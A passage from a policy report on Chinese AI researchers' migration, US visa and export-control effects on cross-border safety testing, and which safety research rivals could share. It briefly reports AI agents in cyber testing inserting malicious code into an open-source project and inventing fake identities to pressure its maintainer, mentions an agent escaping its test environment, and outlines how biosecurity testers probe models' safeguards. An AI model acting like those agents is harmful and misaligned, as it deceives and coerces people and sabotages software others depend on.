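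A head count also understates the loss, because the ten who went to China did unusually well there. Two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and returned in 2023 to start Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models many American start-ups now use. Another returnee, Yao Shunyu, left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent in 2025 and soon became its chief AI scientist, according to Emarat Al Youm's *واشنطن تخشى خسارة سباق الذكاء الاصطناعي أمام بكين بسبب هجرة الكفاءات*, an Arabic version of a Newsweek article. He is not the Yao Shunyu who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind.

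People return to China for many reasons. Will Wang, who left Apple in 2018 and later founded a smart-glasses company in Shenzhen, told CNA in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* that he wanted to be near China's hardware industry. He said he would have needed to be in Silicon Valley to lead in AI.

In October 2026, The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers*, reprinted from The New York Times, reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one in China had made the opposite journey. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* describes that one person as someone who moved from the United States to China, which makes the figure sound like a return rate of about 3 percent. The original wording suggests a comparison between Chinese researchers in America and American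 researchers in China. If so, the ratio shows that China attracts few Americans and doesn't measure how many Chinese researchers go home.

### Where conference authors work

Sheehan and Zhuang took their hundred authors from a sample of 675 produced by the Paulson Institute, an American organisation that studies relations with China. The institute's think tank, MacroPolo, repeated the exercise for NeurIPS 2022. Damien Ma and Yang Binyi of Carnegie China then analysed 10,280 NeurIPS 2025 authors, about 40 percent of those with accepted papers, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), a Greek news report.

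| Authors | Working in the US | Working in China | First degree from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2019 (Paulson Institute) | 59% | 11% | 29% |
| NeurIPS 2022 (Paulson Institute) | 42% | 28% | Nearly half |
| NeurIPS 2022 (Carnegie China's baseline) | 46% | 27% | 46% |
| NeurIPS 2025 (Carnegie China) | 34% | 41% | 57% |

The two sets of figures for 2022 differ, so the 2025 results can be compared only with Carnegie China's own baseline. On that comparison, China has overtaken the United States as the country where more authors work. The share of China-educated authors who work in China rose from 57 to 69 percent between 2022 and 2025.

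These figures cover only people who publish. OpenAI and Anthropic keep many of their methods secret, and employees who work only on those methods don't appear in the sample. If American laboratories publish less than they used to, the American share will fall even if no researchers move.

Because so many more authors now come from China, American employers can attract a smaller proportion of them and still depend on them more. In 2022, 43 percent of the China-educated authors worked outside China, and this group made up about 20 percent of the whole sample. By 2025 the proportion working outside China had fallen to 31 percent, but the group still made up about 18 percent of the sample. Ma noted that China-educated researchers' share of the AI researchers working in the United States had risen by four percentage points.

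The Paulson figures show the same growing dependence. In 2019, 27 percent of the authors at American institutions had a first degree from China. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* puts the 2022 figure at 38 percent. Only 31 percent of the authors at American institutions in the 2019 sample had an American first degree, which is consistent with CSET's estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading researchers in the country were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The dependence can be greater still among the very top researchers. When Meta set up its superintelligence laboratory in 2025, all 11 researchers it named were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

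### Did American policy drive people away?

China's universities and AI companies improved greatly while American policy became more hostile, so either change could explain a rise in departures. Researchers have tried to separate the two effects, mostly by studying what changed after the China Initiative began in 2018. Almost all of this work covers science in general rather than AI.

The best-known study, *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023), used the addresses on scientific papers to find people with Chinese surnames who first published from the United States and later from another country. It counted 900 such departures in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021. Two thirds of those who left in 2021 went to China, compared with about half in 2010. The largest losses were in the life sciences. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports that departures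 rose by 75 percent after the China Initiative began in 2018. But the number was already rising before 2018, and China was spending much more on science, so the initiative cannot explain the whole increase.

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent online between December 2021 and March 2022. Sixty-one percent had considered leaving the United States, and 45 percent of those with federal grants now wanted to avoid applying for them. Many people who consider leaving never do, and frightened scientists may have been more likely to respond. The answers about grants are more telling because most of those who planned to avoid applying gave a specific reason, which was fear of legal liability for mistakes on forms. Many of the academics in the China Initiative cases had faced charges over such mistakes.

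*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) came closer to isolating a cause. The researchers collected the online CVs of 129,223 people who started doctorates in science and engineering between 2008 and 2019. They compared how ethnically Chinese students' choices changed after 2016, when relations between the US and China worsened, with how other students' choices changed. Anything that made American universities less attractive to everyone would affect both groups and cancel out.

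Ethnically Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely than the others to enter an American programme. About 24 percent of the whole sample entered one, so this was a fall of roughly 15 percent. Among Chinese students from the best universities, the drop was 5.7 points. Those who did study in America also became 4 percent less likely to take their first job there. Flynn and colleagues estimate that about 5,760 Chinese students stayed away between 2016 and 2019.

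Flynn and colleagues found that most of these students went to other English-speaking countries, and found no increase in enrolment at Chinese universities. This matters for the security argument because when a researcher goes to Toronto, America loses her work without strengthening its main rival.

The study is weaker evidence about the effect of any particular restriction. The decline began in 2016, before the main measures, and the refusal rate for Chinese student visas had not risen. Output also fell among established researchers whom no policy targeted, including those who were probably Chinese Americans. Flynn and colleagues conclude that perceived hostility put people off more than formal rules did. If they are right, a narrow rule can deter many people it doesn't cover, and repealing it may not bring them back. The study is also limited because its sample ends in 2019, it infers ethnicity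 from names, and people who post a CV online tend to have published more than those who don't.

### Lost papers, funding and collaborators

Several studies measure what happened to the work of scientists who stayed.

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examined investigations by the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, into undisclosed foreign money. It compared 35,140 American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues from other foreign countries. After 2018 the first group published about 2 percent fewer papers than expected, but citations to their papers fell by about 10 percent. In interviews, scientists said they had lost students and collaborators from China and had become reluctant to start new projects there.

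Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison across science and engineering in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*. Scientists who had often written papers with Chinese colleagues received 17.5 percent less federal funding a year than similar scientists who had not. By the end of 2021, 92 percent of the scientists with frequent Chinese co-authors were still publishing, compared with 95 percent of the other group. Those who stopped were concentrated in fields such as engineering and computing. In AI, someone who stops publishing may have joined a company that keeps its research secret, so publication records are a poor measure of how many people the field lost.

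Many of these scientists changed their research topics. The change protected their funding in less sensitive fields, but it did not help scientists in the most exposed fields, such as nanotechnology and electronics, or scientists of Asian descent.

*Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) is less convincing. It covers 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent at American universities. About half of them started after 2018, and the study infers from this that tension has driven out older professors. But the number of professors in the sample grew by about 10 percent a year. At that rate, about half would have started within the last seven years even if nobody had left.

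Supporters of restrictions can point out that Chinese research suffered as well. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese researchers who had collaborated with Americans with others who had collaborated with Europeans. After 2018, citations to the first group's work fell by 6 percent and their papers in top journals by about 9 percent. The effect on China as a whole was modest. Aghion and colleagues estimate that China lost about 4 percent of its publications, and perhaps 20 percent of those in top journals, because these collaborations ended, but both kept growing rapidly.

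Flynn and colleagues found little or no decline in output among researchers in China who had relied on American science, measured by whether they cited American papers rather than whether they wrote papers with Americans. China can apparently keep using published American work after its scientists lose their American collaborators, as one would expect, since export law does not restrict published research.

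*US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian defence think tank ASPI, reports that technical collaboration between the two countries peaked in 2019, and treats the fall as a sign that security policies are working. Fewer joint papers are evidence that researchers have less contact, but not that theft has fallen, because a policy could end thousands of harmless collaborations without stopping any espionage.

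### Students who never arrived

Proclamation 10043, the entry ban on Chinese graduate students with certain military links, is the restriction most likely to affect the next generation of AI researchers. CSET's *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students* forecast, with low confidence, that it would block 3,000 to 5,000 people a year, or 16 to 27 percent of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who start American graduate programmes in science and engineering annually. The estimate relied on data from before the proclamation.

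The actual number of refusals seems to have been lower, at least at first. Consular officers refused 1,964 visas under the proclamation in 2021, according to a Forbes figure cited by The PIE News, a publication on international education. The pandemic was still disrupting travel that year, and the figure leaves out anyone who expected a refusal and didn't apply. The PIE News also describes a doctoral student who visited her family in China, could not get a visa to return and had to continue her course remotely.

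No study appears to have tracked where the refused students went or what they worked on, so it is unknown how much the proclamation harmed American AI research.

The number of foreign graduate students in the US may have fallen by up to 15 percent, according to the latest figures, which the medical news site STAT reported in November 2026 and UA.News cited in *Enrollment of foreign graduate students in the US fell*. The figures cover all nationalities and do not give separate numbers for Chinese students or AI. The two November court rulings against the administration's limits on foreign students came too late to influence those who had already decided not to come that autumn.

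### China's controls on leaving

The Chinese government also restricts AI researchers, aiming to keep them and their knowledge in the country. Since early 2026 it has limited foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. In September officials extended the controls to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). These relatives now need Beijing's approval to go abroad, even for a short trip. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and it is unclear how many families this affects.

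Separate rules on exit bans took effect on 15 September 2026. InfoCom reports that officials can stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country for months or years if those citizens break export controls in a way that threatens China's industrial or technological security. The State Council, China's cabinet, says the rules are meant to protect national sovereignty, security and development interests, according to the South Korean news report *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026).

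Both sides of the American debate can cite these measures. An executive who travels alone is easier to pressure if his family needs permission to leave China, which is the danger supporters of exclusion describe. But the approval rule covers senior people who work in China, not an engineer who has lived in California for ten years. Critics of exclusion can reply that Beijing evidently fears losing these people and their knowledge, and that America helps Beijing keep them by refusing to admit them.

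China's travel controls will also make future studies harder to interpret. If fewer Chinese researchers move to the United States after 2026, some will have stayed because the US refused them and others because China would not let them leave. Bloomberg suggests that the controls may lead ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier, before they are important enough to need permission.

### What high retention leaves out

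One can reasonably argue from these numbers that restrictions do little harm. After six years of investigations, visa delays and talk of banning Chinese students, 87 of the 100 leading researchers were still in America, and Chinese graduates' share of its AI researchers was growing. Sheehan told KrASIA that the country's success in keeping them was "honestly quite surprising". On this reading, researchers complain about American policy but stay for the work and pay.

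However, all 100 had already been admitted to the United States. If a consular officer refuses the Beijing applicant a visa, no retention rate will fall, because the applicant never worked in America. If he later presents a paper at NeurIPS from a Chinese university, he will count as one more graduate who stayed in China, and no one will be able to tell from the data that he had wanted to leave.

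When the United States loses a graduate student to another country, the loss may be permanent. MacroPolo found that 80 percent of AI researchers who went to graduate school in the United States stayed there to work, while 90 percent of those who studied in China stayed in China, according to MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China’s AI talent pool* (2024). If the place of study caused the whole difference, sending 100 students to Chinese graduate schools instead of American ones would lose the United States at least 70 researchers. The true number is probably smaller, because people who want an American career are more likely to choose an American university.

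American policy is unlikely to explain all the growth in the share of researchers who stay in China. Ma told an interviewer that pay there is now fairly close to Silicon Valley levels, and companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot offer work on leading models. He and Yang Binyi think these opportunities and the barriers to entering the United States probably both contributed. The students Flynn and colleagues studied went to other English-speaking countries, so unless that pattern changed after 2019, China's own industry may be the larger cause.

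The evidence that hostility reduces arrivals is stronger than the evidence that it drives out established AI researchers. The size of the effect in AI is uncertain because the best estimate covers all of science and stops in 2019. The visa measures of 2025 and 2026 are too recent to have affected the results of these studies much. For example, most of the people with papers at NeurIPS 2025 had chosen where to study years earlier.

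In a brief for the Quincy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank, Simon (2026) accepts that theft and undisclosed conflicts of interest are real problems. He recommends tighter controls on sensitive work with military uses but opposes broad limits based on nationality. The evidence on students fits that advice fairly well. Limiting access to model weights affects people a laboratory has already hired, whereas a nationality ban also deters students who are years away from such access. But if Flynn and colleagues are right about perceived hostility, politicians who present even a narrow control as a measure against Chinese people could deter students.

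### Safety researchers

There is no good evidence on whether restrictions affect safety researchers differently, because none of these studies separates them from other AI researchers. The nearest evidence is researchers' reluctance to travel, which came out in the lawsuit over the visa policy against "censorship", but those researchers feared punishment for their views, not their nationality.

Safety researchers might be easier to deter than other AI researchers. Some could earn more elsewhere in AI, and those who need access to unreleased models have few possible employers, so one refusal could end their career in the field. They might also be easier to keep within the West, because a researcher who cannot work in San Francisco could join the AI Security Institute in London. Someone could test both ideas by finding out where people who published safety papers at NeurIPS 2019 work now, as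 Sheehan and Zhuang did for their hundred researchers.

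## Safety testing and joint safety research across borders

Safety researchers in London or Beijing can still help make American models safer if they can get the material they need. Anyone can send them published papers, but a laboratory will almost never share the weights of an unreleased model with them. Most joint work needs something in between, such as a set of test questions or a week's access to a model.

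### What has to cross the border

| What crosses the border | How American restrictions apply | What a rival could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Published findings | No export licence, though a visa refusal can still keep co-authors apart | Very little, since it can read them anyway |
| Test methods | No licence if the authors mean to publish; confidential tests about weapons may need one | Little from a test for bias, more from techniques that bring out a model's full abilities |
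| Incident reports | A general description rarely needs a licence; a full record may contain controlled information | Little from a warning, more from a working attack |
| Use of a model | The developer can refuse it, and the Commerce Department has claimed the power to forbid it | Answers, help with cyberattacks, and material for training its own models |
| Weights | The strongest legal case for a licence, although the control list no longer has an entry for them | A finished model that it can run without the developer's safeguards |
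| Internal methods | Subject to export law if the company keeps them secret, though most are probably not on the control list | Help with building its next models |

Some test methods are much riskier to share than others because of what they reveal. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025) point out that some tests depend on techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and developers have since built that instruction into some reasoning models. A test for a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a way to measure progress. Tests for biased answers are much safer to share.

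An incident report is more useful to a rival when it contains more detail. A laboratory can warn others that an AI agent broke out of its test environment without explaining how it trained the agent, but the complete log might show others how to repeat the attack. In October 2026, President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A domestic reporting duty does not by itself give a foreign institute access to the reports.

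Letting a rival use a model gives it a temporary advantage. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. By that measure, denying China the use of a new American model delays its access to similar cyber abilities by months. The delay helps if defenders use it to repair software. But giving a few testers monitored accounts would reveal far less than open access, because copying a model through its answers takes a huge number of questions.

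Outside testers rarely need a copy of the weights, but they may need more access of other kinds in future. RUSI expects developers to depend on outside evaluators having deeper access as models become more advanced. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" but doesn't define it.

### Why a foreign biosecurity expert may need a licence

Testers deliberately try to produce information that export law may control when they check whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes their methods. Testers set the model long tasks, such as designing a pathogen's genetic sequence and drafting its laboratory protocol. They also ask short factual questions, have the model engineer harmless organisms as a stand-in for dangerous ones, and hold extended conversations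 about weapon design. They record what the model told them and how easily they got past the safeguards.

Many of the specialists who can judge the answers come from Canada, Britain and the European Union. Laboratories also use outside testers, including the consulting firm Deloitte and Britain's institute, and some of these testers' staff are foreign. In one example of what foreign experts contribute, described in a paper in *Science*, researchers at American, Swiss and British institutions exposed weaknesses in the screening of orders for synthetic genetic material and helped to repair them.

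The deemed-export rule applies to a specialist who is in the United States on a visa. A colleague could release controlled information to her by sharing a prompt, the model's answer or the report on the results. Fixing a weak safeguard found in the tests may involve another release. One round of testing could therefore require several licences, from two departments, for people of different nationalities.

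The Commerce Department controls unpublished information about producing certain pathogens and toxins, including the Nipah virus, the 1918 influenza strain and ricin. The department requires no licence for sharing some of this information with nationals of countries in the Australia Group, whose 43 members cooperate against the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The Canadian tester could therefore probably read an answer about making ricin. A Chinese specialist would probably need a licence, because China is not a member. An exception covers foreign governments and international organisations that work with the United States or an ally on biodefence, but not private researchers.

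The State Department is stricter about biological agents designed or modified for military use, and requires permission for almost any release of technical data about them to a foreign person. The exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia cover some other military technology, but not this data. If the model explained how to turn anthrax into a weapon, the laboratory would need the department's permission to show the answer to the Canadian tester.

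The exemptions for public information offer only partial relief. A company's confidential test results generally do not qualify, and a model trained entirely on public data can combine facts in ways nobody has published.

Permission from either department can take a month or more, according to Bloomfield and colleagues, while competition pushes laboratories to finish their tests within weeks. A laboratory can use only American testers, test less thoroughly, break the law, or wait while its competitors release their models. But both departments can issue authorisations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people or organisations, so a laboratory that planned ahead would face the delay only once for each regular tester. It would have more trouble if a model showed an unexpected ability and the best person to assess it was a foreign national who had never worked for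 the laboratory.

Using only American testers would not remove every legal risk. A separate Commerce Department rule forbids Americans anywhere in the world from providing support that "may assist or benefit" the making of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think honest testing should not count as such support. They want the government to say so, because testers who fear prison might stop before finding out what the model can do.

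There is little public evidence of how much testing these rules have prevented. In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for a general authorisation to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI knows its own operations, but it had an interest in lighter regulation. Bloomfield and colleagues cite its complaint as a sign of genuine difficulties, but do not identify any test that a laboratory delayed or narrowed.

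They propose that the two departments publish guidance on which licences testers need, guarantee response times, and confirm that honest testing does not break the rule on assisting weapons programmes. They also want the departments to create exceptions for approved organisations, so foreign specialists could take part without individual licences. The government could limit these exceptions to people from low-risk countries and require the organisations to screen staff, keep records and accept audits.

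The exceptions would solve most of the Canadian tester's problem but probably none of a Chinese specialist's. Guidance would be a smaller change and would also help American testers. Under either remedy, the government could still control what models tell the public. Bloomfield and colleagues want to keep some legal pressure on developers, because a company that may be liable when its model gives controlled information to foreigners has a good reason to test the model first.

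### What the June 2026 order did to safety work

The June 2026 order applied to any use of two Anthropic models, so it was much broader than a control on biological information. Mayer Brown notes that it also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Staff on work visas therefore lost lawful access to Mythos 5 for two weeks and to Fable 5 for 18 days, unless the company obtained licences for them.

It is unclear how much safety work this stopped. Anthropic does not appear to have said how many of the affected staff worked on safety, what they had to postpone or whether American colleagues took over their work. The timing was bad, because Anthropic presumably needed people to test the new classifier that ended the dispute. The department's second letter may not have helped much, because it did not let foreign staff use Fable 5, the model whose safeguards were in question.

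Rozenshtein warns that controls could exclude the researchers needed for a repair. This is plausible, but there is no public evidence that any repair took longer for this reason. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, security leaders made a similar complaint about the order's effect on customers, arguing that limits on access put defenders at a disadvantage. Defenders did lose a tool for finding software flaws, though it is not known how many they would have found with it in 18 days.

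Safety testers abroad were foreign persons too. Two months earlier, Britain's institute had been the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the first Mythos model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. Under the June letter, Anthropic would have needed a licence to give the institute Mythos 5. It is unclear whether the institute had any access to the two models while the order was in force.

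The institute was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by about the end of July. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that AI agents in these tests tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. Several institutes testing in different ways are more likely to find such behaviour than a single institute, though an American tester might have found it too.

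Other governments noticed the order. A South Korean official told MLex that American influence over the release of models such as Mythos had caused unease among the leading national safety institutes. This could make the institutes less willing to depend on American companies, but it doesn't show that they have done less testing.

### The White House and Britain's institute

The clearest documented case of a foreign tester losing access came in September 2026, without an export order. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and did not give it to Britain's institute for testing, although comparable American organisations received it. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The article also says the institute received Mythos 5 in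 April, but the model it received then was an earlier one, since Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June.

A possible reason emerged later that month, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the American government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

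An unnamed American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before American partners got the models. The concern is reasonable for a model that is very good at finding software flaws, because a partner could use it to find flaws in American systems. But it justifies a short delay for repairs better than a long exclusion.

The official also said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Yet Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Both statements could be true if American officials had finished with the model early enough for the British to test it before release.

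The request concerned a foreign institution, regardless of its staff's nationality, so an American working for the institute in London would also have lost access. The request was informal, so neither company had an order to challenge in court.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, and that developers could again give the institute early access. The institute is known to have missed one pre-release test. It is unclear whether the request caused this, because Anthropic said only that Mythos 5.1 was available to a set of American organisations.

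The larger harms are still predictions. If American officials test a model first and the company keeps its release date, British testers get only the time left. That could be very little, since outside testers had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. RUSI also predicts that governments will work harder to build their own models, or rely more on open ones, because the June order showed that allies can lose an American model overnight. A group of British companies including BAE Systems has already announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. If such projects succeed, American testers may need a foreign government's permission to examine an important model.

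### What rivals can share

When American researchers work with China, they have to assume that the Chinese state may see anything they share. Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of technical safety research would still be worth considering. They look for four dangers:

- The work could advance the most capable AI systems everywhere, including their harmful abilities.
- It could help the rival catch up with the leader.
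- It could reveal other secrets, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure.
- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then apply these criteria to four areas of research. They judge cooperation on verification and protocols to be easier than cooperation on infrastructure and evaluations, but do not rank the areas within each pair.

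| Area | Example | Main difficulty | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's hardware and security | Less difficult |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | States may promote standards that favour their own companies | Less difficult |
| Infrastructure | Sharing software or computers for safety research | A partner could use them to build more capable or harmful systems | More difficult |
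| Evaluations | Testing models together | The tests may reveal secrets or ways to improve a model | More difficult |

Verification suits cooperation across borders because it mostly means checking claims that somebody has already made. A method for checking how much computing power a company used does not improve its model. Protocols are also suitable because they record what all sides already know. Countries could even agree on standards for protecting model weights while keeping their own security systems secret.

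The four areas are too broad to determine whether a particular project is safe. Infrastructure includes both a shared computing cluster, which a partner could misuse, and *Inspect*, the British institute's testing software, which carries little risk of exposing secrets. Verification includes attempts to prove mathematically how a system will behave, which could uncover abilities its developers did not know about. A government would do better to apply the four criteria to each project.

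The ranking also leaves out benefits, which Bucknall and colleagues chose not to assess. A way to verify training runs will do little to improve safety until governments agree on a limit and let others check that they are keeping to it. A joint evaluation carries more risk, but it might find a dangerous ability in a model that is about to go on sale.

Under these criteria, the Beijing applicant could work with American colleagues on a method for confirming that a company trained a model on a particular dataset, but they would have good reason to keep him out of a project on how a model might attack American power stations. A ban on Chinese nationals would exclude him from both projects.

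### Joint work that already exists

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which countries agree on a goal and pursue it separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. The American and British institutes have collaborated, for example by testing OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. Most official contact with China has been coordination.

The least sensitive joint project is the International AI Safety Report, a review of what researchers know about AI's abilities and risks. The British government led work on the interim edition, published in May 2024, and 30 countries contributed, including the United States and China. Writing the report requires little more than published findings, so export law hardly affects it. In a similar project, the Singapore Consensus of 2025, researchers from several countries, including the United States and China, agreed on priorities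 for safety research, such as assessing risks and keeping control of systems after release.

In the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Western and Chinese scientists meet unofficially and issue joint statements. At their meeting in Venice, they named verification as a possible subject for joint research. These meetings can identify work that governments might later support, but the statements don't commit anyone to sharing methods or models.

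Members of the international network of national safety institutes have run a joint pilot test using *Inspect* and *Moonshot*, a similar tool from Singapore. China was not among the network's founding members, so the test is evidence about cooperation between friendly governments.

Contact between the American and Chinese governments has been slower. Their presidents first discussed AI at a meeting in 2023, and officials held a separate dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. For the channel to be useful, they will have to decide what counts as an incident, how serious it must be and which details to send. Bucknall and colleagues consider this kind of protocol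 relatively safe to develop with a rival.

Academics have needed less official help to work across borders. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the country whose researchers most often wrote AI safety papers with Americans, and it was still first in 2022, the last year with complete data. Most American safety papers, however, had no foreign co-author. These figures show that cooperation survived the China Initiative, but not how much there would have been without it. They also predate the visa measures of 2025 and 2026 and exclude unpublished work inside laboratories.

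### Objections to working with a rival

Methods that make AI safer can also make it more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer uses the ratings to train the model. This can teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model more useful. The country that leads in AI might therefore prefer to keep an improved method to itself, even if joint work would benefit both countries equally. That is a good reason not to develop new training methods with a rival, but it hardly applies to discussing published methods, which the rival already has, or agreeing on how to report accidents.

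Critics can also argue that a research partnership would give spies cover. An inspector who visits a data centre to count chips might note how the guards and locks work, and a visitor to a workshop might ask about work beyond the papers presented. Contact can transfer skills even without spying. Microsoft set up a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI everywhere. The laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. The United States and China both benefited from the laboratory, and it is hard to say which benefited more.

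Partners can limit what each side sees. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let others fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Researchers could similarly design an inspection that confirms one fact about a data centre and reveals little else. They could also develop verification software in public and pay outsiders to find backdoors. Conversation is harder to limit. A laboratory could send only people who know none of its important secrets, but they might also know less about the safety problems of its newest models.

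A partner may also receive more information than it shares. If only American companies reported accidents through the new channel, China would learn where American systems fail and the United States would learn nothing in return. The usual answer is to start with small exchanges and stop if the other side does not reciprocate. Some warnings are worth sending even if nothing comes back, because an accident in a Chinese laboratory could harm Americans. Joint evaluations are more vulnerable to this problem, since one side could submit its best model while the other submits an old one.

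### The precedent of the nuclear locks

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues cite this as a case in which a leading country helped its rival for its own benefit. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had these devices, because an unauthorised explosion could have started a war. The early devices were also simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

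An AI counterpart to a warhead lock might be a technique that reliably stops a system from copying or improving itself without human approval. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a country could share such a technique if doing so lowered the risk for everyone and revealed no sensitive information. Keeping sensitive information secret may be difficult. An American could describe a simple lock without describing the warhead, but a method for controlling an AI system may make sense only to someone who knows how the developer built the system.

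Verification research has a closer precedent in the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify nuclear limits, including in the Joint Verification Experiment. This work helped them make progress on arms control. Each side had to show the other enough to support a claim about its own weapons, but did not have to help the other build better ones.

A deeper objection to sharing locks is that they may encourage a rival to take more risks. A government that trusts its control over its nuclear weapons may spread them among more units or keep them readier to fire, and an army that trusts its AI systems may give them more dangerous jobs. Whether sharing a safeguard is wise therefore depends on what the rival would do without it. If China would deploy a system anyway, Americans are safer if the system has the safeguard. But if China is holding back only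 because the system is unreliable, Americans may be safer if China does not learn how to fix it.
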